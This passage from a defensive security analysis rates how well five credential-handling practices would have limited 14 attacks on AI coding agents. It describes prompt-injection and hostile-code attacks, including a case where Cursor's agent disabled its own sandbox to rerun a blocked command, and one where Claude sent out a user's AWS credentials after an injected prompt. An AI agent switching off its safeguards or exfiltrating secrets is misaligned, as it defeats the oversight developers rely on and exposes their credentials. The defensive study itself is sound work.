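A token that expired after an hour would have limited the Nx theft but made no difference to GitLost. A fair comparison of the practices needs one list of incidents, chosen by a rule that doesn't favor any practice.

### Which incidents are on the list

An incident is on the list if it meets three conditions:

1. It became public between August 2025 and November 2026.
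2. The victim, the finder or an investigator has described it first-hand.
3. A coding agent, its settings, its saved sessions or its extension put secrets or private code within an attacker's reach.

The attack Willison described in May 2025 falls outside the date range. So does the flaw in Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025), which let websites connect to a local server run by Claude Code's editor extension. Datadog wrote about it in August 2025, but Anthropic had published its advisory in June. The third condition excludes the TanStack attack, which needed no coding agent, and Glow Labs' screenshots, which were neither secrets nor code. The Nx theft still counts because its script made the victims' AI tools search for files.

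Findings by several researchers about the same weakness share one entry, as with the work of Meged, Guan and Microsoft on agents that run in GitHub Actions. A campaign that hurt two groups gets two entries if the groups had different ways to defend themselves.

### Six more cases

Noma's researchers, who also found GitLost, discovered a flaw they called SneakPeek in the Claude Code Desktop pane that automatically previews HTML files the agent reads or edits. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* describes how an attacker hides a script in a test report in an ordinary-looking repository, and the script runs when a developer asks Claude Code to review the report. The pane was supposed to block scripts, but it opened large files in a different way that skipped the block. The script could then read files on the laptop and send them out without a permission prompt. Cybersecurity360's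 *SneakPeek* lists SSH keys, credentials for AWS, GitHub, npm, Kubernetes and Docker, and Claude's own login tokens among the data at risk. The researchers got past Anthropic's first patch, and a complete fix followed in August 2026. The attack didn't require the model to obey a hostile instruction, so training it to resist injection wouldn't have helped.

Forever Security found related weaknesses in the browsers built into five coding assistants. According to Help Net Security, in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, the assistant offered a link to a local page while setting up a hostile project, and a single click on it let the page read the rest of the disk. In the researchers' test, the page collected SSH keys, .env files and npm tokens. In Cursor, a web page hid a command that the agent then asked to run, and the developer needed to press only one key to approve it. Cursor's sandbox stopped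 the first attempt, but the agent then disabled the sandbox and ran the command a second time, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Copilot's browser could show a false address above a fake login form. Cursor and GitHub fixed their flaws in October, but Codex and VS Code had no fix as of 29 October.

Anthropic and Microsoft rejected Forever's reports because the developer had already agreed to trust the project. Forever's Gal Weizman replied that everyone agrees to this because the tools are unusable otherwise. Anthropic accepted a report that Noma filed one day after Forever's, so the Claude Desktop part of this case may overlap with SneakPeek.

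The tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace affected at most 5,000 users, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. It had the official extension's identifier, so checking the publisher's name wouldn't have exposed it. Calum Hall, whose company Phorion found the hostile code, writes in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) that it ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, with the permissions of the editor and its user. It authorized the attacker's SSH key, then opened a tunnel so the attacker could connect. It also sent out the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). It didn't send their values, but an attacker could use the names to decide which machines to search first. On most Macs and Windows machines the attacker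 couldn't have logged in, because the extension lacked the administrator rights to turn on SSH.

Cursor was the other victim in that campaign. It lost stored agent sessions containing credentials, which Network Security Magazine says were mostly from 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* adds that Cursor noticed the intrusion and replaced the exposed credentials, but the attacker already had one that could publish extensions. The session records and the tampered extension therefore have separate entries.

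The thefts involving LiteLLM and Trivy fit the list only loosely, because neither tool is an agent. LiteLLM is a gateway through which coding tools reach language models, and Trivy is a security scanner. They are included because LiteLLM gives agents access to their models. The consultancy Thoughtworks cites Wiz's research on TeamPCP, the group that later claimed the May 2026 wave of the Shai-Hulud worm. In each case, attackers used stolen credentials within hours and then explored the victims' cloud environments.

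In July 2026, Mozilla's AI security programme, 0DIN, demonstrated an attack on Claude Code that starts from a GitHub repository with nothing visibly wrong in it. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) lists prompt injection and a reverse shell among the risks. A reverse shell is a connection that gives an attacker a command line on the victim's machine. The attacker can then run commands directly with the developer's permissions, even if the model later refuses to.

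The last case uses the connection to the model provider, which an agent with a remote model can't close. Claude Code reads some settings from a file in the repository, so that everyone on a project shares them. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* points out that any contributor who can commit to the repository can change that file. A hostile project could therefore set the false model address mentioned earlier and receive the user's API key. According to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution*, this flaw has a severity score of 5.3 out of 10, while two others disclosed with it each score 8.7, although this is the one that exposes a key directly. Anthropic has fixed all three. Cybernews also reports that a researcher accused Anthropic of quietly fixing two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox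 that could have let attackers get around its restrictions and steal credentials.

### The verdicts

Each practice can take several forms, and some of them do more than others. The verdicts assume these:

- Short-lived tokens last one hour wherever the service can issue expiring ones. Passwords and keys without that option stay as they are.
- With narrow scope, each credential opens one repository, package or service, and permits only the actions the work requires.
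- The secret manager puts a secret into the environment of the program that needs it, and no secrets lie in plain files. The agent still runs under the developer's account.
- The credential-free container holds the agent and the commands it runs, while a proxy outside adds the credentials. The editor, its extensions and any desktop application stay on the laptop.
- With a separate machine identity, the agent has its own account on each service. Somebody has granted its permissions deliberately, but not necessarily narrowly.

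The verdicts "prevented", "reduced" and "unchanged" mean the same as before, and each verdict is for one practice used alone. For a demonstration, the harm is what an attacker could have taken by the same method. Hostile text works only if a model follows it. Hostile code here means anything the machine carries out without the model's agreement, including the false address in a settings file.

| Incident | Kind | Short-lived tokens | Narrow scope | Secret manager | Credential-free container | Separate machine identity |
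|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx package theft | Real, code | Reduced | Prevented | Reduced | Reduced | Unchanged |
| Cline's publishing token | Real, text | Prevented | Reduced | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| LiteLLM and Trivy thefts | Real, code | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Unchanged |
| Cursor's session records | Real, stolen key | Prevented | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Unchanged |
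| Tampered Claude Code extension | Real, code | Unchanged | Reduced | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Published Claude Code settings files | Real, accidental leak | Reduced | Reduced | Prevented | Reduced | Unchanged |
| False model address in project settings | Demonstration, code | Reduced | Reduced | Unchanged | Prevented | Unchanged |
| Mozilla 0DIN repository | Demonstration, text | Reduced | Reduced | Unchanged | Prevented | Unchanged |
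| GitLost | Demonstration, text | Unchanged | Prevented | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Azure DevOps injection | Demonstration, text | Unchanged | Prevented | Unchanged | Unchanged | Reduced |
| Agents in GitHub Actions | Demonstration, text | Reduced | Reduced | Unchanged | Prevented | Unchanged |
| SneakPeek | Demonstration, code | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Built-in browsers | Demonstration, code | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Unchanged | Unchanged |
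| Planted file that redirects Claude Code's login | Demonstration, text | Reduced | Unchanged | Unchanged | Prevented | Unchanged |

Some of these cells could reasonably go the other way.

For short-lived tokens, Nx is "reduced" because expiry would have stopped the exposure of private repositories but not the first upload. Cline is "prevented" because the thief waited days to use the npm token. Cursor's session records are also "prevented" because tokens recorded in 2025 would have expired long before the theft, assuming Cursor's internal tools could issue expiring credentials, which Cursor hasn't confirmed. The tampered extension is "unchanged" because a backdoor that stays on the machine can collect every new token. For the settings files, expiry would have helped with tokens and cloud keys but not with ordinary database passwords.

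Narrow scope's most generous rating is for Nx, because it assumes that the stolen tokens couldn't have created the repositories the script uploaded to. Azure DevOps is rated "prevented", but narrow scope there requires a separate account. The tampered extension is rated "reduced" because the attacker would still have found all the narrow credentials on the laptop, which together would have given access to a fair amount. Cursor's records are rated only "reduced" because the key that started the theft was already narrow. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the key gave read-only access to one shared storage bucket. That bucket contained credentials for other systems.

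A secret manager would have prevented the settings-file leaks if developers had used it as intended. The SneakPeek and browser cases are rated only "reduced" because two of the three most exposed files in those cases, SSH keys and the agent's own login, often stay on disk even when a developer uses a manager. Nx is also rated "reduced", because most of the damage came through a GitHub login that wasn't stored in a manager. A manager would not have helped against the tampered extension or the 0DIN attack, because an attacker with the developer's command line can request the same secrets as the developer.

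The container verdicts depend on where the hostile code runs. Nx is "reduced" because the package would have found no credentials inside a container, but some victims were infected through an editor extension on the laptop. SneakPeek and the browser flaws are "unchanged" because a desktop application read the secrets. The tampered extension might have done less harm if it had been loaded inside the container, but the verdict assumes the ordinary set-up. LiteLLM and Trivy are "reduced" because a scanner can work in a container without cloud keys, but a gateway has to hold the keys it uses. The settings files are "reduced" because proxies mostly add credentials to web requests, and many of the leaked secrets were database passwords.

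Giving the agent a separate machine identity is rated "reduced" for one incident, Azure DevOps, because the agent there had inherited everything its developer could read. In GitLost, the agent already had its own token, which was too broad. Cline's agent already ran with its own limited permissions.

### Counting the verdicts

Six of the fourteen entries are real events and eight are demonstrations. Hostile text and hostile code account for six entries each. The other two, Cursor's session records and the published settings files, involved neither.

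| Practice | All 14 | Real events (6) | Demonstrations (8) | Hostile text (6) | Hostile code (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | 2 prevented, 9 reduced | 2 prevented, 3 reduced | 6 reduced | 1 prevented, 3 reduced | 5 reduced |
| Narrow scope | 3 prevented, 10 reduced | 1 prevented, 5 reduced | 2 prevented, 5 reduced | 2 prevented, 3 reduced | 1 prevented, 5 reduced |
| Secret manager | 1 prevented, 5 reduced | 1 prevented, 3 reduced | 2 reduced | None | 4 reduced |
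| Credential-free container | 4 prevented, 4 reduced | 4 reduced | 4 prevented | 3 prevented | 1 prevented, 2 reduced |
| Separate machine identity | 1 reduced | None | 1 reduced | 1 reduced | None |

Containers would have prevented the most incidents, four, but all of them were demonstrations. Researchers who study agents tend to attack the agent, which a container encloses, while real attackers more often got at the developer's whole machine, a build server or a company's stored records. Short-lived tokens would have prevented two real events and no demonstrations. The real attackers waited days, weeks or longer before using the secrets they had taken, but a researcher's demonstration is complete once the token leaves the machine, so a short lifetime doesn't prevent it.

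Secret managers would have made no difference in any of the six hostile-text cases, either because the agent could still have got the secret or because it leaked something that wasn't in a manager, such as a private file or its own login. They would have done better against hostile code that searched only fixed places.

Narrow scope would have changed 13 of the 14 outcomes, more than any other practice, but it usually would have reduced the harm without preventing it. It would not have changed the outcome of the redirected login, where the token was already of the narrower type and still let the thief use the model.

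### If attackers work around the practice

The counts so far assume that attackers would have done exactly what they did. A stricter count assumes that they know about the practice and take the simplest known way around it, and that developers and administrators make the usual mistakes.

| Practice | Attackers do the same as before | Attackers work around the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | 2 prevented, 9 reduced | 1 prevented, 1 reduced |
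| Narrow scope | 3 prevented, 10 reduced | 2 prevented, 11 reduced |
| Secret manager | 1 prevented, 5 reduced | 4 reduced |
| Credential-free container | 4 prevented, 4 reduced | 2 prevented, 6 reduced |
| Separate machine identity | 1 reduced | None |

Ratings for short-lived tokens fall the most, because attackers can get around them by acting faster, as those in the Nx and Cline cases could have done. Cursor's session records stay "prevented" because a token that expired a year ago is useless to a thief, however fast they act. The settings files stay "reduced" because a temporary token saved in one would often have expired before the file reached GitHub.

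For narrow scope, only the Nx cell is downgraded, to "reduced". The script could have sent out what it stole some other way, but each stolen token would still have given access to only one repository.

If secrets were kept in a secret manager, hostile code in the Nx and LiteLLM cases could use the manager's open login or read the environment of a running program. The verdicts for SneakPeek and the built-in browsers stay the same, because most of those flaws let a page read files but not run the manager's command. The verdict for the settings files drops from "prevented" to "reduced", because an agent that queries a manager may type the returned password into a command.

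The container's rating drops from "prevented" to "reduced" for the 0DIN repository and for agents in GitHub Actions, because hostile commands inside the container can still send requests through the proxy. It keeps its "prevented" rating for the two cases of a redirected model login, because the login isn't in the container and can't be stolen from there. The machine identity loses its only entry in the table if the administrator copies the developer's permissions into the new account, which is the quickest way to set one up.

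Under both readings, narrow scope changes the most outcomes, 13, and the separate machine identity changes the fewest. The container changes eight under both, but its four-to-three lead over narrow scope in outright prevention becomes a tie at two, so that lead is unreliable. Short-lived tokens drop from eleven changed outcomes to two, which moves them from second place to fourth, behind secret managers. Under either reading, the order by number of changed outcomes stays the same after dropping the LiteLLM and Trivy thefts, which barely fit the rule, and merging SneakPeek with the built-in browsers.

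Real attackers fall somewhere between the two readings. The attackers behind the Nx and Cline incidents waited, while the group that hit LiteLLM and Trivy acted within hours. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google's researchers described an attacker who used AI tools to plan, build and run a mass credential theft in under six hours. If that speed becomes normal, the stricter column will be the better guide to what short-lived tokens prevent.

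### How far to trust the counts

Nobody has re-run these incidents with the practices in place, so every verdict is a judgement based on published accounts, and someone else might judge several of them differently. With only 14 entries, changing one verdict could tie narrow scope with the container in the number of incidents prevented, so only the large gaps mean much.

The counts also give every incident the same weight, although the Nx theft exposed thousands of private repositories and GitLost exposed a test file that belonged to the researchers. For readers who care mainly about harm that has already happened, the six real events are more relevant, and narrow scope and short-lived tokens do best on those.

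The sample includes only incidents that people chose to publish. Researchers publish attacks that work, usually on popular products, and many of them work for companies that sell a defence. Real thefts become public only if somebody notices them, and most of the large organisations that Wiz contacted after the Nx theft hadn't noticed it. The hostile-text figures are the weakest in this respect, because only one of the six cases, Cline, was a real attack, and nobody has proved how the thief got in. The sample also leaves out data thefts at Uber and Notion that Network Security Magazine reports are linked to the Fireworks breach, because neither is known to have involved a coding agent.

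Attackers are already adapting to some of these practices. Infosecurity Magazine reports Google's finding that malware from UNC6780, the group that sells stolen AI credentials, takes tokens from the memory of GitHub's build machines and uses them to publish packages that pass automated trust checks. Knostic's *Revoking Your Token Won't Save You* describes malicious VS Code extensions that use a developer's GitHub login to set up access to the account that lasts even after the developer revokes the token, changes the password or uninstalls the extension. If such an extension needs only a few seconds with a valid token, a one-hour expiry won't stop it. A token without permission to change account settings might, which is another reason to limit a token's scope.

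### Which combinations cover the most

Narrow scope and the credential-free container make the best pair. One or the other would have prevented seven of the 14 incidents, and in every incident at least one of them would have changed the outcome. They complement each other because the container stops credential theft, while narrow scope limits what an injected agent can do with access it legitimately has. The container would not have stopped GitLost or the Azure DevOps injection, and narrow scope would not have stopped the redirected login.

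Adding short-lived tokens raises the number prevented to nine by covering Cline and Cursor's session records. Adding a secret manager raises it to ten by covering the settings files. A separate machine identity prevents no additional incidents, but on Azure DevOps it's how an administrator gets narrow scope. Under the stricter reading, the best pair prevents four incidents, and all five practices together prevent five. These totals only add up the separate verdicts, so they leave out any combined effect. Two practices that each reduce harm could do more together, since a thief limited to one hour and one repository can do less than a thief under only one of those limits.

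For every incident on the list, at least one of the five practices makes some difference, but for the tampered extension only narrow scope does. None of the practices would have prevented the tampered extension, the LiteLLM and Trivy thefts, SneakPeek or the built-in browser flaws. In at least three of these four incidents, hostile code reached the developer's machine through a tool the developer trusted, and the code ran outside any container around the agent. To keep secrets from such code, a developer would have to work on a separate machine that has no secrets, or run the editor and the desktop application inside the boundary as well.

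None of the five practices would have prevented the TanStack attack, which isn't on the list, because the hostile code ran inside the job that was allowed to publish.

Delaying updates may work better against tampered releases. Thoughtworks suggests a short review period before a team installs newly published versions of its tools. The tampered Claude Code extension, the main malicious Nx versions and the unauthorised Cline release were each available for less than 12 hours, so a team that waited a day before installing anything new, including automatic updates, would have avoided all three. It would have needed exceptions for urgent security fixes, such as the one for SneakPeek, and would have relied on other people to install the bad versions first and notice the problem.

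## What each practice costs, set against what it prevents

Narrow scope changed 13 of the 14 incidents in the count, but a team that adopts it has to replace its tokens, wait for approvals and find another way to do jobs that narrow tokens can't. All five practices take time to set up and some time every working day, and each one breaks something. The container also saves some time, because a developer who uses one answers fewer permission prompts.

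### Tokens that expire during the job

Short-lived tokens add little work if a program renews them. Buildkite, whose software runs build pipelines, gives an example in *Check out GitHub code without long-lived credentials on self-hosted agents*. An administrator turns on one setting, and each build machine receives a token that can only read one repository and expires after an hour. A job that pushes commits still needs another credential, because the token only allows fetching code.

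Without automatic renewal, expiring tokens can interrupt long sessions. An agent that works for three hours on one-hour tokens needs at least two renewals, and if one fails, the agent gets an authentication error partway through the job. Changing a stored secret can also interrupt work. According to Docker, when a developer changes a secret that all Docker Sandboxes share, a running sandbox doesn't get the new value until the developer recreates that sandbox.

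Some tools don't accept expiring credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88% needed a credential, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. A team can set an expiry date on a personal token, but then someone has to replace it by hand.

Teams also put off replacing a leaked token because revoking it breaks the pipelines that depend on it, according to GitLab. GitLab now has a trial feature in its Ultimate plan that replaces a leaked GitLab token and has an agent update the pipeline. The feature can't undo the change, and scripts elsewhere that used the old token stop working immediately.

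### What narrow GitHub tokens couldn't do

In July 2026, GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* listed six things that fine-grained tokens couldn't do:

- contribute to public projects that the user doesn't belong to
- work in a repository where the user is an outside collaborator
- reach several organisations with one token
- use GitHub Packages, which hosts software packages
- call the Checks API, through which programs report test results
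- open project boards that belong to a personal account

Five of these gaps already existed in March 2025, according to GitHub's *Fine-grained PATs are now generally available* (2025). The gaps matter most to open-source contributors, who may have to use a classic token instead. They matter much less for an agent that works in one company repository, where only the lack of support for Packages and the Checks API is likely to cause trouble.

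The daily burden is making and approving tokens. An organisation can require an owner to approve each one, and until then the token can read only public material. GitHub also limits each person to 50 fine-grained tokens, so a developer with 60 repositories couldn't have one for each. On the afternoon of 10 August 2026, nobody could create a fine-grained token on GitHub's website for about an hour. GitHub's *Disruption with creation of fine grained personal access tokens* (2026) says the form returned people to their token list without an error message, while classic tokens still worked. Classic tokens give broader access, so a developer in a hurry had a reason to use one instead.

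Limiting an agent's access is getting easier. Until October 2026, a program that created repositories needed a permission that also let it delete and transfer them. GitHub (2026) has now added a permission that only allows creating them. GitHub also lets a repository's administrator add an app that the organisation has already approved, without asking an owner again.

npm has added a narrower token for publishing. In GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026), an automated job can submit a new version, but a maintainer has to approve it with two-factor authentication. That costs a minute or two per release. The token can still change which existing version npm labels as the latest, so a thief could steer users to an old version with a known flaw. npm plans to end direct publishing with tokens that skip two-factor authentication in January 2027. Projects that rely on those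 tokens will therefore have to pay for a change soon, whether or not they care about agents.

### Learning to use a secret manager

The best evidence on secret managers comes from *It Should Be Easy but* (Neil, Mungara et al., 2025), a laboratory study by researchers with no vendor's product to promote. They watched 21 computer science master's students use Doppler, HashiCorp Vault Secrets or Infisical for the first time. Almost all of the students had handled secrets at a company before. Each had 30 minutes to store a secret and retrieve it from the command line, then another 30 to pass it to a small Python program that had previously contained it in plain text.

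The students struggled to remove the secret from the code securely, even though the researchers gave them links to the right documentation. They mostly blamed the documentation, which left out details of commands, had too few relevant examples and described the same command differently in different places. Some turned to other websites, which usually helped less, or tried workarounds. The three tools differed in how long the tasks took but not in how well the students succeeded.

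The study sampled only students at one university, and a new developer at a company could ask a colleague for help. But the study also left out some of the slowest work, such as finding every existing copy of a password and deciding who may read it. Neil and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which developers said that setting up and learning these tools made them hard to adopt.

After that, there is little daily work. Developers have to log in, and a new colleague can't run the project until somebody grants access. All three tools had free versions, so a small team may not need a licence.

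### What stops working inside a container

A container takes much longer to configure than to start. Anthropic says Firecracker, software for running very small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability.

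The credential-injecting proxy adds its own failures. Varlock says that for any service with a credential rule, its proxy doesn't support gRPC or WebSockets, two common ways for programs to exchange a stream of messages. Some libraries reject the placeholder key because it doesn't look like a real one, so the developer has to write one that does. Docker can't keep a browser login out of the sandbox for third-party agents, so developers using those agents need an API key instead.

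Isolating an agent is harder for mobile developers. Apple's Xcode runs only on macOS, so an agent in a Linux container can edit an iPhone app but can't build it. If the developer builds it on their everyday laptop, the agent's code runs on the same machine as the developer's secrets. A separate Mac without credentials avoids this, but it costs money and slows down testing. Work that needs a connected phone or other local hardware often takes extra configuration too.

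Isolation can also hide the agent from a company's own security software. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes customers who asked why their monitoring tools couldn't see inside the virtual machine of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

### Agent accounts that somebody has to look after

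An administrator can create an account for an agent in minutes. The continuing work is checking its permissions, keeping track of who is responsible for it and deleting it when the job ends. A forgotten account with a working key is one more secret for an attacker to find. The number of accounts is already growing. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* describes a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS in which 76% of organisations reported more use of accounts and keys that belong to programs.

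Large companies have faced another obstacle, because some enterprise-wide automation required a classic token. In October 2026, GitHub (2026) let them use GitHub Apps for more of this work.

### The prompts that a container saves

Claude Code's permission prompts are supposed to let a person stop a dangerous command, but people tire of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

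Anthropic also tested this more directly. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was promoting auto mode. Even so, manual approval is a weak defence if it catches only about one dangerous command in seven.

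A sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts because commands inside it don't need approval. In October 2025, Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts in its own use of Claude Code. At that rate, a developer who used to see 50 a day would see eight, and might read them more carefully.

This benefit is now smaller for many developers. Auto mode, which became the default on Claude's individual and Team plans in August 2026, removes most of the prompts even without a container. Another 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Developers who use that mode probably need a container most, even though it saves them no time.

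### How many teams use these practices

Most surveys on agents' credentials come from companies that sell a remedy, and they cover all business agents, not just coding agents. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports one that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, produced with Aembit, which sells access control for agents. In it, 52% of organisations used an application or workload identity for agents, 43% used a shared or general service account, and 36% gave the agent its own identity, with some doing more than one of these. Only 35% reported agents in their development pipelines. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's.

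Strata, which sells identity software, found that 44% of organisations authenticated agents with fixed API keys, 43% with usernames and passwords, and 35% with shared service accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes identical figures for how confident organisations were in their identity systems, so both are probably reporting the same survey. The survey also found that only 21% kept a real-time list of their agents.

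The available figure for containers is poor. *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026), a short news summary, says 30% of enterprises sandbox their high-risk agents, and only 20% of those with over 1,000 employees do. It also reports a "60-point" gap between a 63% incident rate and that 20%, although the difference is 43 points. Shared and permanent credentials are common across the surveys, but none of the surveys gives a reliable rate for coding agents.

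### A team of 20 developers

Suppose 20 developers each work 220 eight-hour days a year and use a coding agent on their laptops. One of them is also the administrator, and an hour of anyone's time costs $100. Three agents run on the team's build server. The hours below are assumptions, not measurements, and readers can replace them with their own.

| Practice | Time to adopt | Time to keep |
|---|---|---|
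| Short-lived tokens | 24 hours for the administrator, half an hour per developer | One minute per developer a day, one administrator hour a month |
| Narrow scope | 16 hours for the administrator, two per developer | One request per developer a month, taking the developer 15 minutes and the administrator five |
| Secret manager | 30 hours for the administrator, three per developer | 20 seconds per developer a day to log in, two administrator hours a month, and a licence at $10 per developer a month |
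| Credential-free container | 40 hours for the administrator, four per developer | Three minutes per developer a day, three administrator hours a month |
| Separate machine identity | 20 hours for the administrator | One hour per agent each quarter, and eight hours a year to create and retire accounts |

Running the container takes 20 × 220 × 3 minutes, or 220 hours, plus 36 hours for the administrator. The same arithmetic gives the other totals, with the licence converted into 24 hours of work. The last two columns divide the first year's hours by the number of incidents changed and the number prevented, using the count that assumes attackers act as they did before.

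| Practice | Hours to adopt | Hours a year to keep | Incidents prevented | Incidents reduced | First-year hours per incident changed | First-year hours per incident prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | 34 | 85 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 60 |
| Narrow scope | 56 | 80 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| Secret manager | 90 | 72 | 1 | 5 | 27 | 162 |
| Credential-free container | 120 | 256 | 4 | 4 | 47 | 94 |
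| Separate machine identity | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 40 | None prevented |

The team should adopt the practices in order of fewest hours per incident prevented, starting with narrow scope, then short-lived tokens, the container, a secret manager and separate identities. No two practices prevented the same incident, so adopting one doesn't reduce what the next one prevents. The order is the same if attackers work around the practices. Narrow scope then takes 68 hours per incident prevented, short-lived tokens 119 and the container 188, while a secret manager and separate identities prevent nothing. A build-server agent may need its own account before anyone can narrow its access, so some of the identity work belongs in the first step.

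Short-lived tokens rank second and the container third, but the two are close. If the container took each developer one minute a day instead of three, it would require 57 hours per incident prevented, slightly less than short-lived tokens.

The container could rank first if the time it saves on permission prompts is counted. If each developer answers 40 prompts a day at ten seconds each, an 84% reduction saves each of them 5.6 minutes a day, or about 411 hours a year for the team. That exceeds the 256 hours of upkeep by enough to cover the set-up time within the first year. At about 25 prompts a day per developer, the time saved equals the upkeep. A team that already uses auto mode saves very little, so for that team the container stays third.

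All five practices would take 833 hours in the first year, about 2.4% of the team's working time. Narrow scope and short-lived tokens together would take 255 hours, or 0.7%. If a theft took up a week of every developer's time (800 hours in all), these two practices would save as much time as they use by preventing one such theft every four years. All five would have to prevent nearly one a year. The 14 incidents don't show how often a given team will be attacked, but for most small teams, narrow scope and short-lived tokens are much easier to justify than the full set.

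### A lone developer and a large firm

| Place | Team of 20 | Lone developer | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow scope | Credential-free container | Separate machine identity |
| 2 | Short-lived tokens | Narrow scope | Narrow scope |
| 3 | Credential-free container | Short-lived tokens | Short-lived tokens |
| 4 | Secret manager | Secret manager | Credential-free container |
| 5 | Separate machine identity | Separate machine identity | Secret manager |

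A lone developer can use a ready-made sandbox instead of designing one for colleagues. Three of the four incidents that the container prevented began on a developer's own machine, with a planted file or a hostile project. Limiting a token to specific repositories helps less when the developer has only a few, and the gaps in fine-grained tokens are a nuisance for anyone who contributes to other people's projects. A narrow token is still the right one to use in the sandbox's proxy wherever it works. Turning on expiring logins for GitHub's command-line tool takes minutes, so there is no reason to wait until the rest is finished. A separate account for the agent is hardly worth setting up.

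In a firm with 2,000 developers, one set of container settings can serve everybody, so the administrator's hours matter less, but approvals matter more. If each developer makes one token request a month and each request takes five minutes to review, the reviews take 2,000 hours a year, which is more than one full-time job. The firm therefore has to automate most approvals and use apps in place of personal tokens. It also can't narrow the access of agents it doesn't know about, and the survey that found only 21% had a real-time list of agents suggests that many firms have some they don't know about. An inventory and separate accounts therefore come first, although they prevented nothing by themselves. The secret manager comes last because a large firm probably has one already and only needs to extend it to agents.

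### Spending the effort on other defences

A team could rely on models that resist prompt injection. A model that never followed an injected instruction would have prevented all six hostile-text incidents, more than any of the five practices would have, and updating a model takes the team almost no work. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode.

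Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how the newer models would do against attacks adapted to them. Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt but 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. A stranger who can open issues on a public repository can make 100 attempts.

A model also can't easily resist an instruction from its own user. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine work but told Claude to send out the employee's AWS credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped it, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials folder out of reach. Five of the six real events in the count didn't depend on hostile text.

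There is a stronger case for spending the money on blocking outbound traffic, which also protects source code and any keys that a clean-up missed. But the data in the Nx theft, GitLost and the published settings files all left through GitHub, which most development teams can't block. In Claude Cowork, a hidden instruction made Claude use an attacker's API key to upload a user's files to Anthropic, whose address the network rules had to allow. Anthropic fixed this by limiting credentials, using a proxy that accepts only the session's own token.

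Ganesan proposes a more thorough change, in which each agent's keys stay in secure hardware and a stolen token is useless on another machine. He points out that vaults and proxies hide bearer credentials from the agent but don't replace them. He hasn't built a full version, and his design has a person approve high-risk actions, so it could bring back some of the approval prompts that people stop reading.

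A team can combine these defences with limiting secrets, because model updates need no separate budget and a container with a proxy usually includes control of outbound traffic. The exception is a company with its whole product in one repository, where narrow scope does little. It should set up the container first and focus on a short list of permitted addresses.
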